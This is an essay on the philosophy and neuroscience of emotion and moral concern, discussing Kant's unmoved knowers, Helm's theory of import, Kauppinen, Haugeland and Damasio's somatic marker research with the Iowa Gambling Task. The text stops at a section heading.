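# Emotion and Moral Concern: How Feeling Makes Things Matter, and Whether Anything Else Can

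## What it means for something to matter to someone

Many philosophers and scientists hold that emotion makes the world matter to a creature, and that concern for others grew out of emotion. Immanuel Kant made a strong version of the first claim in his lectures on metaphysics. He imagined that all rational beings lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure while their knowledge grew without limit. They would know every object without being moved by any of them, and "everything would be the same to them". David Chalmers cites this passage in *Sentience and Moral Status* as a challenge to his own view that a conscious being without pleasure, pain or emotion could still have goals and pursue them.

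One of Kant's beings could watch a child fall into a pond and know how deep the water is, how long the child can hold its breath, what the parents will go through afterwards, and how many ducks are on the pond. On Kant's hypothesis, nothing would make the child's breath matter more to it than the ducks. In *Affective Engagement*, Robert Pál-Wallin (2025) puts the same thought positively, saying that our affective life has an indispensable role in "constructing a world in which things matter".

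Kant is a surprising source for the idea, since his ethics rests on practical reason and he was not speaking of emotion in quite the modern sense. Uri Eran points out in *Kant's Theory of Emotion* that Kant had no obvious equivalent of the English word. He associated some of what we now call emotions with the feeling of pleasure and displeasure, and others with the faculty of desire. In the lecture, he took away only pleasure and displeasure. Philosophers still argue over the further claim that nothing else could then move anyone.

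### A child in a pond

An ordinary person in low spirits is walking home by the water when a child slips on the bank and goes under.

Affect is the family of states that are pleasant or unpleasant. She goes through several of them in a few minutes: low spirits, alarm, the pain of the cold when she wades in, and relief when the child coughs. A state's valence is its pleasantness or unpleasantness. Charlie Kurth (2022), in *Emotion*, pairs valence with arousal, a scale from deactivated to energized. Researchers sometimes call the combination "core affect". Her low spirits and her alarm are both unpleasant but differ sharply in arousal.

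Her alarm is an emotion, an affective episode about something, unlike a mood such as gloom about nothing in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) breaks a typical episode into components, which here would be her appraisal that the child is in danger, a racing heart, a change in her face, an unpleasant feeling, a narrowing of attention onto the water and a readiness to run. According to *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, most researchers on human emotion accept some such list and think the components are only loosely coordinated. Emotions also have what philosophers call a formal object, the property a person implicitly ascribes to a thing by having the emotion, such as danger in the case of fear or loss in the case of sadness. An emotion is mistaken when the thing lacks that property, as her alarm would be if the child turned out to be a doll.

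Feeling is the conscious side of all this, what it is like to be alarmed or relieved.

She also believes that the child is in the water and wants the child out of it. Philosophers distinguish belief from desire by "direction of fit". If a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change, but if a desire doesn't match the world, the world should change. This definition doesn't include pleasure, so it allows for desires without affect. Some philosophers instead make a feeling of satisfaction part of what a desire is. Emotions are harder to classify. Pál-Wallin reports that some philosophers group them with beliefs, while others have suggested that they have both directions of fit, or neither.

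Caring lasts longer than any of these episodes. The child's father, asleep after a night shift, cares about his child but feels nothing. So if caring consists partly of emotions, it has to consist of dispositions to feel them, such as fear when the child is in danger, relief when the danger passes, and grief if the child dies. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same distinction between disposition and episode with the example of a wowho fears dogs even when none is near. The philosopher Bennett Helm says that a thing has "import" for someone who cares about it, meaning that it is worth that person's attention and action. Whether import has to come from emotion is disputed, and a definition will not settle it. Chalmers grants that someone could stipulate that caring is affective, but replies that a being without affect would still value things.

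### Helping, preferring, and concern

Moral concern means treating another's welfare or claims as important for their own sake when we attend, deliberate and act, even if this requires some sacrifice. Several other things look like moral concern to an onlooker.

Helping is the behaviour most easily mistaken for concern. Antti Kauppinen (2022) observes in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?* that worker ants routinely sacrifice themselves for their colony, evidently from instinct. A passer-by might rescue a child in the hope of a reward, or to impress a companion. Kauppinen calls such conduct altruistic behaviour because it promotes another's interests and may leave the helper worse off. He reserves "psychological altruism" for cases where the helper also desires the other's good, and not merely as a means to some later benefit.

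A preference that others do well is closer to concern, but it can still fall short. Someone may prefer that the child live only because a death would close the park for the summer, which makes the preference a means to something else. Someone else may sincerely want the child to live for the child's own sake, and say so if asked, yet walk on to avoid ruining his new shoes. His preference has too little effect on him to count as concern, because it doesn't hold his attention or outweigh anything when he decides what to do.

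Kauppinen also sets apart moral agency, by which he means acting because one thinks the act is good or required. Moral agency often leads to helping, but people can regard vengeance as a duty too. A rescuer might also wade in to save a child solely because a rule requires it. If she follows the rule because of what the child is owed, she has concern for the child; otherwise, her concern is only for the rule. Nobody can tell which is true from the rescue alone.

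People can act in the same way from different motives, as a case that Kurth describes shows. In October 2018 a gunman killed eleven people at a Pittsburgh synagogue before police shot and wounded him. Ari Mahler, the trauma nurse who treated the gunman, was Jewish and had worried that his own parents might be among the dead. Mahler later said he had acted out of love. A colleague who thought only of professional duty could have dressed the same wounds with the same care. The main evidence for Mahler's motive is his own account, which deserves some weight, though people can be mistaken about why they act.

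The word "matter" is also ambiguous. A rare stamp can matter to a collector without mattering morally, and the child in the pond matters morally even if nobody on the bank takes notice. Chalmers is mostly concerned with moral status, which he defines roughly as mattering in moral decisions for one's own sake. He argues that conscious beings without affect would have about as much moral status as humans do. His main support is the judgement that it would be monstrous to kill such a being to save an hour's drive. If he is right, people would owe a good deal to Kant's unmoved knowers, but it would not follow that the knowers cared whether the child drowned.

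### Three readings of the claim

"Emotion makes things matter" can mean at least three different things.

On the causal reading, animals came to have concern through emotion. Kauppinen sets out the usual evolutionary explanation: natural selection can favour animals that help their kin and regular partners, but something has to prompt an animal to help when the occasion arises, and prosocial emotions are a good candidate. They capture attention and motivate the animal without deliberation, and unlike reflexes, they let it adapt its response to the situation.

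On the constitutive reading, concern consists partly of emotion. If someone lost every disposition to fear, hope or grieve for the child, whatever remained would not be concern, however useful it might be. This doesn't follow from the causal reading, because concern that emotion helped produce could continue without it, just as someone who learned to swim with a float can swim without one.

On the phenomenal reading, the emotion must also be felt. If a state did everything alarm does in the passer-by but didn't feel like anything to her, it would not give her concern for the child.

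The readings stand or fall on different evidence:

| Suppose it turned out that… | Causal reading | Constitutive reading | Phenomenal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| something other than emotion produced concern in animals | fails | could stand | could stand |
| some being has concern and no emotions at all | could stand | fails | fails |
| some being has concern through emotions that it never feels | could stand | could stand | fails |

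The phenomenal reading adds a condition to the constitutive reading, so if the constitutive reading is false, the phenomenal one is too. The causal reading is a claim about how concern actually came about, so an imagined being cannot refute it. A stronger version, which says that only emotion could ever produce concern, would be refuted if engineers built concern into a machine by other means.

Kant's thought experiment starts with fully formed rational beings and removes something from them, so his claim is about what being moved depends on now and doesn't bear on natural history either. The claim could be true because feeling is part of being moved, or because feeling is a separate but necessary cause of it, and his sentence doesn't settle which.

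### Four jobs

The claim also runs together several things that emotion might do. At the pond they would look like this:

- It makes a thing important. Out of everything in view, the splash takes over the passer-by's attention and the ducks drop out of it.
- It moves action and sustains it. She goes in, and she keeps going when the water reaches her chest.
- It makes another's welfare count. She is after the child's safety, and would not settle for being spared the sight of a drowning.
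- It gives norms their hold. Had she walked on, she might have felt guilt, and her neighbours anger, and the prospect of either gives "help a child in danger" a force that a printed notice lacks.

A mental state can make something important to a person without moving him to help. Horror at the sight of a drowning child makes the accident important to a bystander, but it may move him to turn his back. Substitutes for emotion can also be partial. A lifeguard's training gets him into the water quickly, perhaps more reliably than fear would, and it may keep him swimming. But training doesn't by itself make the child's life matter to him for its own sake, since he could go through the whole drill for his wages. So evidence that training, reasoning or plain desire can replace emotion in moving people to act is not yet evidence that it can replace emotion in concern.

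### What would count as doing without emotion

Whether a proposed substitute for emotion really is a substitute depends on what an emotion is, which is disputed. William James held in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes as they occur, so we are afraid because we tremble. The standard objection is that the passer-by's fear is about the child, not her own pulse. Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum identify emotions with evaluative judgements, so that to fear for the child is to judge that the child is in danger. This explains why the fear is about the child, but it has trouble explaining fear in infants and animals, who arguably cannot make such judgements, and in people who are terrified on the Grand Canyon's glass walkway while knowing it is safe. Christine Tappolet and others treat emotions as perceptions of value. On their view, the walkway can seem dangerous to someone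 who knows it is safe, much as a pencil in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Helm objects that seeing the pencil as bent is not irrational, whereas fearing the walkway is at least mildly so.

A fourth approach identifies an emotion by what it does. *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance* reports a definition by the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs, who takes emotions to be "functional biological states" and reserves the word "feelings" for the conscious experience of them. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino identifies emotions with causes of readiness to act, which a creature may or may not feel. Scientists disagree about whether to separate emotion from conscious feeling in this way. *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* recounts that Antonio Damasio extends emotion to all living organisms, including bacteria, while Lisa Feldman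 Barrett and Joseph LeDoux want to reserve emotional language for conscious states.

A very calm rescuer might judge that the child is in mortal danger and that this matters more than anything else she could be doing, then wade in with a steady pulse and no unpleasant feeling. Whether this is concern without emotion depends on the theory of emotion. On James's theory it is, because she has no bodily upheaval to feel. For a strict judgement theorist she is afraid for the child, because the judgement is the fear. (Solomon and Nussbaum themselves require more than a bare judgement. Solomon's judgements include a desire, and Nussbaum's have some of the turbulence of emotion built in.) A perceptual theorist will want to know whether the danger struck her or she worked it out. On a functional theory she may well have an emotion she doesn't feel, provided some state in her is seizing her attention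 and pushing other business aside as fear does. If so, she fits the constitutive reading on a functional theory, though she is a counterexample to it on James's.

James's theory also implies that there are no unfelt emotions, since it holds that every emotion is a feeling. On this view, the constitutive and phenomenal readings are equivalent. Distinguishing them requires something like a functional theory. The term "functional emotion" refers to a state that plays the causal role of an emotion whether or not anyone feels it, so people can discuss such states without first agreeing on whether they are emotions proper. The Open Encyclopedia lists as unsettled whether artificial systems could have emotions without being able to experience anything.

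Even in ordinary cases, it is uncertain what counts as an emotion. Kurth asks whether curiosity is one, since it is usually close to neutral in both valence and arousal. He also notes that hunger and tickles have a definite feel but are surely not emotions. A being that cared about nothing except finding things out, and pursued that from curiosity, would count as motivated without emotion only on lists of emotions that leave curiosity out.

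Either side can easily win this argument by how it defines "emotion". The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that some judgement theorists answer every counterexample by stretching the word "judgement", until the identification of emotions with judgements is true but uninformative. "Emotion" can be stretched in the same way. If any state that makes a thing important to someone counts as an emotion, then emotion makes things matter and no discovery could show otherwise. If only felt bodily upheaval counts, then even a fairly ordinary person who stays calm while rescuing someone is enough to refute the claim. Anyone who proposes a substitute for emotion therefore has to say what the substitute lacks, whether that is bodily change, valence, consciousness, or the power to interrupt everything else.

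## How patterns of emotion make a thing important

There was no end to the facts the passer-by at the pond could have considered. The bank was muddy, her bus was due, the ducks had scattered and it was a Tuesday. To do anything useful, she had to treat a few facts as relevant and ignore the rest. She couldn't have sorted them by examining each one, because there were too many and the child would drown within a minute or two.

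Researchers in artificial intelligence met the same difficulty when they tried to write programs that reason about everyday situations. Ransom, in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, traces it to a 1969 puzzle about how a program can update its picture of the world after an action without listing everything the action leaves unchanged. The philosopher John Haugeland gives an example of the wider problem in an interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). A program has to translate "The box was in the pen". A human translator sees that a box wouldn't fit inside a fountain pen and chooses the word for a playpen. The program may store the sizes of boxes and pens, but it also stores many other facts about them, and it has to work out that size is the relevant one. If the previous sentence was about a missing microfilm, the box could be tiny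 and the pen a fountain pen.

### De Sousa on salience

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed in 1987 that emotions spare people this search by "controlling the salience of features of perception and reasoning" (quoted in Ransom). When the passer-by is alarmed, the child, the distance and the depth of the water stand out. She reasons only about what stands out, so she has few options to compare and few consequences to follow up. The bus never occurs to her, so she doesn't have to decide against it. Seager describes emotional response, on this proposal, as nature's solution to the problem of detecting relevance.

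Ransom accepts part of this. Once a person knows what situation she is in, emotion can help her narrow her options, as when dread makes her rule out a job offer before she has thought it through. But Ransom argues that she can't use emotion to recognise the situation in the first place, because the emotional charge of most things depends on the situation. A knife is welcome when someone is making supper and frightening in a stranger's hand. Darwin observed that soup in a man's beard is disgusting, though neither soup nor beards are. So a person must identify the situation before the right emotion can arise. There are exceptions, such as a hawk, which makes a rabbit bolt whatever it was doing before. But Ransom thinks that few things are so uniformly bad for humans, and that the rabbit's response is too close to a reflex to explain intelligent choice. She concludes that emotion is at most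 one shortcut among several.

Her main target is the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory that things carry stored emotional tags, which the brain reactivates during a decision. The objection is less damaging if emotion and understanding of a situation develop together. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, describes how this can happen. A person hears an insult and feels a flicker of anger before she understands the situation. The anger holds her attention on the speaker, so she notices his wry smile, realizes the insult was a joke, and stops being angry.

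A more serious difficulty for de Sousa is that attention can follow learned relevance without any obvious emotion. In a standard experiment, people report a target's features more accurately when an arrow has first pointed to where the target will appear. The arrow doesn't need to frighten or please anyone. Present-day language models usually interpret correctly the sentence about the pen that Haugeland took from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, and they learned from text which facts bear on which. Unless something in them counts as an emotion, learning can do much of the selecting without it. De Sousa may well be right about how people and animals select so quickly, but it doesn't follow that only emotion could do it.

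Being salient is also different from being important. The arrow draws a volunteer's attention to a corner of the screen she doesn't care about, and a flashing billboard can draw the attention of a driver who resents it.

### Helm's felt evaluations

Bennett Helm's theory of import is about this difference. In *Emotions and Motivation*, when Helm calls a thing worthy of someone's attention and action, he means more than that attending to it would be allowed or useful. His example is a clean house. If someone says that a clean house matters to her but rarely notices the dirt, or notices it and never feels called to clean it, her claim stops making sense. She has to be steadily vigilant and ready to act, and Helm thinks that this vigilance and readiness come mainly from emotions. He calls emotions "felt evaluations", and *Constituting import*, a chapter of his book *Emotional Reason*, explains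 that to have one is to be pleased by things going well or pained by things going badly.

Suppose that a man's friend is climbing alone in winter. She is three hours late, a storm has come in, and he is afraid for her. On Helm's analysis, his fear has three objects:

- The target is what he is afraid of, which is the storm.
- The formal object, as in any fear, is danger.
- The focus is the thing that already matters to him and makes sense of the fear, which is his friend. The same storm over an empty valley wouldn't frighten him.

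The fear is warranted if his friend really does matter to him and the storm really does threaten her, or reasonably seems to.

By being afraid, he also commits himself to other responses with the same focus. He ought to feel hope when he hears the rescue helicopter, relief if she telephones from a hut, grief if she is dead, and anger at the shop if it knowingly sold her a bad rope. He also ought to want to act, such as by ringing the rescue service or driving up to the car park. He is committed to all this even if he hasn't thought of it. In the same way, someone who believes that the hut is north of the pass is committed to believing that the pass is south of the hut, even if it has never crossed her mind.

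Helm calls the resulting pattern projectible and rational. It is projectible because it extends to situations that haven't come up, so anyone who knows the man well can predict how he would react to the news that she had lost her job. It is rational because he ought to have each response, given the others, so a missing one is a failure on his part as well as a surprise. Helm's central claim is that to have import is to be the focus of such a pattern of emotions and desires.

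In creatures that can make evaluative judgements, those judgements are also part of the pattern, and judgements and emotions can each be grounds for correcting the other. Helm describes his daughter, who dreads presenting her science project to the whole school. After thinking it over, she judges that it is an exciting opportunity, and she ought then to feel less afraid. He also describes walking down an unfamiliar street at night and telling himself that he is perfectly safe. If his fear persists, it may show that the judgement was wishful thinking.

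Helm points out that the theory doesn't require the focus to be oneself, so the climber can matter to the man without being a means to his own comfort. But a clean house can have import in the same sense. The theory explains how anything comes to be important to someone, and concern for others requires more than that.

### When a response is missing

The telephone rings, the friend is safe in a hut, and the man feels nothing.

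He may have been awake for thirty hours. Helm allows for isolated lapses, which are inappropriate but don't break the wider pattern. If the man is overjoyed to see her the next day, we wouldn't conclude from one flat minute on the phone that he doesn't care.

It may also turn out that he is relieved only when she mentions that his car, which she had borrowed, is undamaged. Then the focus of his fear was the car. An observer who watched him pacing the kitchen couldn't have known this, because fear for a friend and fear for a car can look the same for an hour or two. The difference shows in his later reactions. Helm's account has the practical advantage of giving an observer something to look for besides the man's own report.

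Or he may have none of the emotions we would expect. He hadn't noticed that she was late, he wouldn't have grieved, and her good news has never pleased him, yet he insists that she matters to him. Helm finds this hard to make sense of. In *Freedom of the Heart*, Helm describes a similar but more sympathetic case, an executive called Martin who judges that he is neglecting his wife and children. Martin resolves to spend more time at home, finds it a chore, and is troubled to find that he feels no great loss. Helm uses the case to argue against Harry Frankfurt's view that caring is a matter of the will, since Martin can make himself attend his daughter's soccer games but can't start to care about them by deciding to.

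Martin worries about his coldness and is trying to cure it, which suggests that he already cares about his family to some degree. Helm's theory can account for this because it includes judgements and desires in the pattern, along with emotions. When a person's judgements and desires generally fail to match her emotions, Helm says, there is no clear fact about what really has import for her. He doesn't say how many of these responses a person can lack and still care, but ordinary talk about friendship has no exact threshold either.

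### The charge of circularity

The account looks circular. The man's fear is warranted only if his friend has import for him, and she has import for him only because he is disposed to have fears like this one. Helm raises this objection and accepts the circle, but denies that it is vicious. In his view, import and emotion arise together, and neither makes sense without the other. He also rejects the usual choice between the two directions of fit, because he thinks emotions both respond to import and help to create it.

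This reply works well against the worry that no emotion could ever be mistaken, because a single fear can fail to fit the whole pattern. If the man feels a sudden pang over a stranger's lost umbrella, and nothing he feels before or after matches it, the pang isn't a response to anything that matters to him. He also can't make things matter at will. Helm criticises the philosopher Jesse Prinz for holding that representing something as valued is enough to make it valued, because people could then produce reasons for themselves simply by judging. Nobody can produce years of hope, fear and relief that way. The reply is less helpful in explaining how something starts to matter. When the man first worried about his friend, a few weeks after they met, there was hardly a pattern for the worry to fit. Presumably she came to matter to him by degrees, but that is awkward to explain if the emotions make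 sense only as a whole pattern.

A different worry is that nothing outside the pattern determines whether it is correct. In a review of *Emotional Reason*, Vierkant objects that Helm's only test of whether an evaluation is correct is its coherence with the rest. When feeling and judgement conflict in Helm's examples, the conflict is always resolved the way most readers would want. Vierkant sees nothing in the theory to prevent the opposite resolution, which could produce a coherent but absurd outlook. A man whose hopes and fears all centre on ruining a rival would have as coherent a pattern as the climber's friend does.

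The theory survives this as an account of what matters *to* someone, since the rival's ruin does matter to the man who craves it. Helm separates what has import for a person from what ought to have it, and he needs further argument to deal with what ought to. Coherence among the man's emotions can't by itself explain why his friend's life deserves his attention and the rival's ruin doesn't.

### The same pattern without feeling

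Suppose a rescue service builds a system to look after this one climber, and the system feels nothing. It watches the forecast, lets any threat to her interrupt its other tasks, sends out a team when she is late and recalls the team when she phones. Afterwards it traces the faulty rope to the shop and stops recommending that shop.

It has counterparts to all three of Helm's objects: it registers the storm, classes it as a danger, and does so because of the climber. Its responses are also projectible, and they supply the vigilance and readiness to act that Helm requires. It is less clear whether they are rational in his sense. If the system failed to recall the team after her call, it would be malfunctioning by its designers' standards, but the same is true of a broken thermostat. Helm requires the earlier responses themselves to commit the agent to the later ones. A system that detected its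 own inconsistency and revised its evaluations to remove it would come closer to meeting this requirement, and it is not obvious that what it still lacked would be feeling.

Helm would deny that anything matters to the system. He contrasts genuine agents with chess-playing computers, which pursue goals that aren't worth pursuing *to the computer*. In Vierkant's retelling, the contrast is with a dog that wants to go outside because it values the fresh air. But the dog can feel and also has a wide range of connected responses, such as whining at a closed door, perking up at the sight of the lead and sulking when the walk is off. The chess computer has neither the feeling nor the range of responses, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two it would need for its goals to matter to it.

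Grief may be a better test. If the climber dies, the man can do nothing more for her, yet he goes on thinking about her for years. Helm counts crying out of sorrow as an action that has a point without being a means to anything further, because the crying is itself the mourning. A system built to protect her would have no task left and could delete her file. Engineers could instead make it keep her at the centre of its plans. A defender of feeling would then have to say what the man's mourning has, besides pain, that the system's lacks.

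Helm answers that emotions are feelings by definition, and that we can hardly make sense of someone who cares but never responds emotionally. That is a judgement about what makes sense to us, and it doesn't follow from the pattern he describes. Someone who identifies emotions by what they do could say that the system has emotions it doesn't feel. Helm's theory therefore supports the constitutive reading better than the phenomenal one. The pattern seems essential to caring, but a separate argument is needed to show that the emotions in it must be felt.

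### Kauppinen on grasping value

One possible reason is that people who feel no emotion don't fully understand what they are responding to. Kauppinen's *How Emotions Grasp Value* (2024) illustrates this with a scene from *Les Misérables*. Jean Valjean, embittered by years of hard labour, steals a coin from an orphan boy just because he can. He knows at the time that this is wrong, but when guilt and shame overwhelm him later that night, he sees the wrongness more clearly than ever before.

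Kauppinen compares the change to a thought experiment about Mary, who has learned about colours in a black-and-white room and then sees a ripe tomato. She already knew that tomatoes are red, but only now is it manifest to her what redness is. Kauppinen argues that values need a special kind of experience to become manifest, because they call for a response. If something is disgusting, there is reason to avoid it. An experience that fully reveals this must therefore be pleasant or unpleasant, and must direct the person to do something. In his view, guilt directs her to make amends to repair a relationship, and fear directs her to get away to protect herself. Each also directs her to treat something about the situation as a decisive reason unless weighty considerations count against it. Kauppinen can't think of any experience with these features that isn't an emotion or something close to one,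 such as a felt aversion.

One objection is that people sometimes seem to grasp a value calmly. Kauppinen borrows from Peter Goldie the case of a zoo visitor who knows that a gorilla is dangerous, but feels fear only when he sees that its cage is open. An experienced keeper might understand the danger just as well without being afraid. Kauppinen suggests that fear may be about what a person can't manage, so the keeper would miss nothing by not feeling it. He expects that whenever people seem to grasp a value without emotion, they either feel something or don't grasp it fully. This makes his view hard to refute by example. Someone who denies that full understanding has to show up in experience can accept everything he says about Valjean and still hold that the keeper's understanding is complete.

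Kauppinen also argues from the limits of emotion. In one experiment, people offered more money to treat one child, who was named and described, than to give the same treatment to a group of eight. People seem to find it hard to feel, and hard to take in, how much worse eight deaths are than one. We should expect this if feeling and grasp are linked as he says. But the same result shows that grasping a value isn't always the best guide to it. Someone who works out the numbers and gives to the eight responds better to what is at stake than someone who gives to the one out of strong feeling.

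Kauppinen's claim is about understanding, and he says that people can know what is wrong without feeling it. He also allows that emotion need not motivate. A reader may be angry about slavery in eighteenth-century Haiti but not be moved to do anything, since nothing can be done. So a person without feeling could still know that her friend was in danger and act on it. But she would lack the understanding that, in Kauppinen's view, makes the danger hard to rationalise away and helps to make someone virtuous. He does insist that emotions must be felt. Some theories allow a philosophical zombie, which functions as a human does but has no conscious experience, to have full-blown emotions, and he regards this as a "deal-breaker". He starts from that conviction and offers no separate argument for it.

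### Attention and changes of outlook

A simpler explanation of Valjean's night might be that he finally paid attention to what he had done to the boy. Jonna Vance and Preston Werner have similarly argued that moral sensitivity is largely a matter of attention. On their view, people's attention tends to go to features that make a moral difference, such as someone wincing in pain, and they need no special perception of wrongness.

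Hutton agrees that this explains why one passenger on a subway train notices that a woman is uncomfortable and another doesn't, why the observant passenger is less likely to misread her, and how people recognize a scene as a moral situation at all. But attention by itself supplies only non-moral facts. Someone can attend closely to the woman's discomfort and still need a way to get from that to the thought that she is owed a seat.

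Hutton's main evidence is a passage in Tolstoy's *A Confession*. As a young man, Tolstoy believed in progress and thought that executions were sometimes justified because they served it. Then he watched one in Paris, saw the head separate from the body and heard it thump into the box, and knew that no theory of progress could justify this. Hutton points out that Tolstoy already knew what a guillotine does. If a friend had mentioned the thump in a debate about progress, it would have been a weak objection. If Tolstoy had only attended to these facts, he should have applied his old theory to them. Hutton explains that Tolstoy instead felt horror and repugnance, formed the belief that the execution was wrong, and gave up the theory that conflicted with it.

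This is more convincing than attention alone, because emotions can conflict with people's principles. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about turning in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, even though he sincerely believes he should. Still, *A Confession* is one man's later account of his own conversion, and some philosophers hold that people who change in this way are always applying moral beliefs they already had. Tolstoy may have already believed, without being fully aware of it, that killing a helpless man is wrong, and seeing the execution made him aware of it.

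Emotion can also change an outlook for the worse. Hutton grants that an upbringing can leave people with hostile feelings towards harmless sexual preferences, and these feelings may seem as revealing as any others to those who have them. He thinks emotions can still lead to moral knowledge in people who notice signs that a feeling is misplaced and discount it. They may need other emotions or reasoning to notice these signs, so the knowledge may not come from emotion alone.

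### "Computers don't give a damn"

Haugeland held that nothing matters to a machine. Epoché Magazine (2023) quotes him as saying "Computers don't give a damn". The interview with Pagondiotis shows that he was talking about commitment and the ability to take responsibility, rather than coldness.

Haugeland's example is science. Scientists put their theories at risk by making claims that experiments could contradict. Someone who didn't give a damn whether theory and observation agreed couldn't be a scientist, because she would have no reason to resolve a conflict between them. Haugeland calls the duty to resolve such conflicts ordinary responsibility. If a conflict persists after every effort, scientists have a deeper responsibility to consider giving up the whole theory. He believed that thoughts and words can be *about* things only because someone holds them answerable to those things in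 this way, so that it is possible to be wrong.

Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, applies the idea to large language models. Drawing on Heidegger, he argues that understanding anything at all requires care and the capacity for responsibility. He opposes "additive" theories of understanding, which hold, roughly, that a system could first understand language and have care added afterwards. If he is right, a language model that doesn't give a damn doesn't understand the sentence about the pen either, even if it translates the sentence well.

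None of this requires much warmth. A scientist could be cool towards everyone she knows and still give a damn about an anomaly in her data for thirty years. Haugeland's thesis becomes a claim about emotion only if we add something like Helm's theory, which implies that a scientist committed to getting it right ought to be frustrated when the result won't replicate and pleased when she finds out why. That is plausible of human scientists, but the support comes from Helm's theory rather than Haugeland's. Even then, her concern would be for the truth, and she could have plenty of that without minding what happens to her assistants.

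Haugeland's case against machines is weaker than his account of commitment. He says that people can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a computer must run whichever program has the highest priority. He considers the reply that a person who refuses out of love or conscience is only following a higher-priority rule of her own. He calls this reply "absurd, and even vile", which shows how strongly he rejected it but isn't an argument against it.

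## What happens to concern when feeling is damaged or dulled

Neurologists have treated people who seem to have almost no emotional responses. If emotion makes things matter, then things in general, including other people, should matter less to these patients.

### Elliot

Antonio Damasio describes one such patient, whom he calls Elliot, in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot was in his thirties, a good husband and father with a job at a business firm, when a tumour began to press on his frontal lobes. Surgeons removed the tumour and the tissue it had damaged. This was mainly in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, or vmPFC, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence, memory and language. But he could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort a client's papers by date or by size, and he lost his job. He then went into business with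 a disreputable partner and lost his savings. His marriage ended, and a second marriage also failed.

The story upset Damasio more than it upset Elliot. After looking at pictures of burning houses and of people about to drown, Elliot said that such subjects used to stir him but no longer did.

Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether the patient had forgotten how people ought to treat each other, and found that he hadn't. He could think of plenty of ways to handle an awkward social situation and foresee their consequences. His reasoning about whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife was at least as mature as that of most adults. But at the end of one session, after listing many options, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

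Elliot is probably the closest real person to one of Kant's unmoved knowers. But his case is better evidence about decisions than about concern, because nobody measured how much he cared about his wife and children before or after the operation. A man who can't choose between two ways of filing papers may also miss his daughter's birthday, however much he loves her. Patients like him also don't lose all emotion. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, vmPFC damage blunts affect but also makes people react more strongly to events around them.

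### Somatic markers

Damasio's explanation of Elliot's trouble is the somatic marker hypothesis, which is the source of the stored emotional tags that Ransom criticises. "Somatic" means bodily. *Unconscious knowledge* describes the mechanism, which works roughly as follows when a man considers going into business with someone shady:

1. He considers the option. Something like it went badly for him before, and his vmPFC has stored a link between that kind of situation and the bodily upset that followed.
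2. The link sets off a bodily signal, such as a sinking stomach. More often the brain skips the body and only simulates the change, which Damasio calls the "as-if body loop".
3. The signal biases him against the option, whether or not he notices it.
4. He reasons about the options he still takes seriously, and chooses one.

On this hypothesis, Elliot gets no signal at the second step, so all the options look about equally good and he has to work through every one.

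If Damasio is right, emotion makes some options stand out and moves people to act. But his somatic marker hypothesis doesn't explain why people care about anyone else's welfare. Somatic markers that worked well would also help a swindler avoid unreliable partners and pick people who are easy to cheat.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues designed a card game to test the hypothesis. The player starts with a loan of play money and turns over cards from four decks, one at a time. Every card wins something and some cards also carry a loss. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the original payoffs, which for each run of ten cards come to:

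| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | five, between 150 and 350 | −250 |
| B | 100 | one of 1,250 | −250 |
| C | 50 | five of 50 | +250 |
| D | 50 | one of 250 | +250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to C and D. Patients with vmPFC damage went on preferring A and B.

In a 1997 experiment, Bechara and colleagues also recorded skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so with arousal, in ten healthy players and six patients. The healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, even though they couldn't yet say what was wrong with it, but the patients didn't. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2025 review, notes that such patients do respond to wins and losses once they happen, but don't develop the responses that come beforehand. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were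 bad and still chose them. That is a very small number of people, but if the result is reliable, people can know that an option is bad for them without the knowledge having much influence on what they do.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the interpretation in 2004. They questioned healthy players more often and in more detail, and found that those who favoured the good decks nearly always knew enough to explain the preference without an unconscious bodily hunch. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity* (2013), Fernie and Tunney questioned players after every ten cards and recorded their skin conductance. Learning followed players' knowledge of the decks, not bodily signals that distinguished good decks from bad.

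In partial defense of the hypothesis, *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* objects that critics seem to assume that somatic markers must be unconscious or replace reasoning, when Damasio is committed to neither. A player might know that deck B is bad partly because reaching for it has begun to feel bad. This defense saves the hypothesis but leaves the gambling task as much weaker evidence for it.

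A second challenge came from people with pure autonomic failure, whose bodies can't produce the signals because the nerves that control sweating, heart rate and blood pressure have degenerated. Heims and colleagues (2004) gave them the task, and they played about as well as healthy people. Damasio can reply that their brains use the as-if loop, but the hypothesis then becomes difficult to test, because neither the presence nor the absence of a bodily response would count against it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) rejects the bodily route altogether. On Damasio's own account, the brain has already evaluated the outcome before the body responds, so it is unclear why the decision should have to wait for signals from the body.

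These results count against a role for bodily feedback more than against a role for emotion, unless James's theory of emotion is right. On a functional theory of emotion, a player with autonomic failure can be wary of deck B without sweating.

Another possible explanation for the patients' poor play is that they had trouble revising what they had learned about a deck's value, which could happen with or without a loss of feeling. Deck B pays 100 a card and has no loss until the ninth, so the worst decks look the best at first and players have to change their minds. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with vmPFC damage played about as well as healthy people.

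### Pushing the large man

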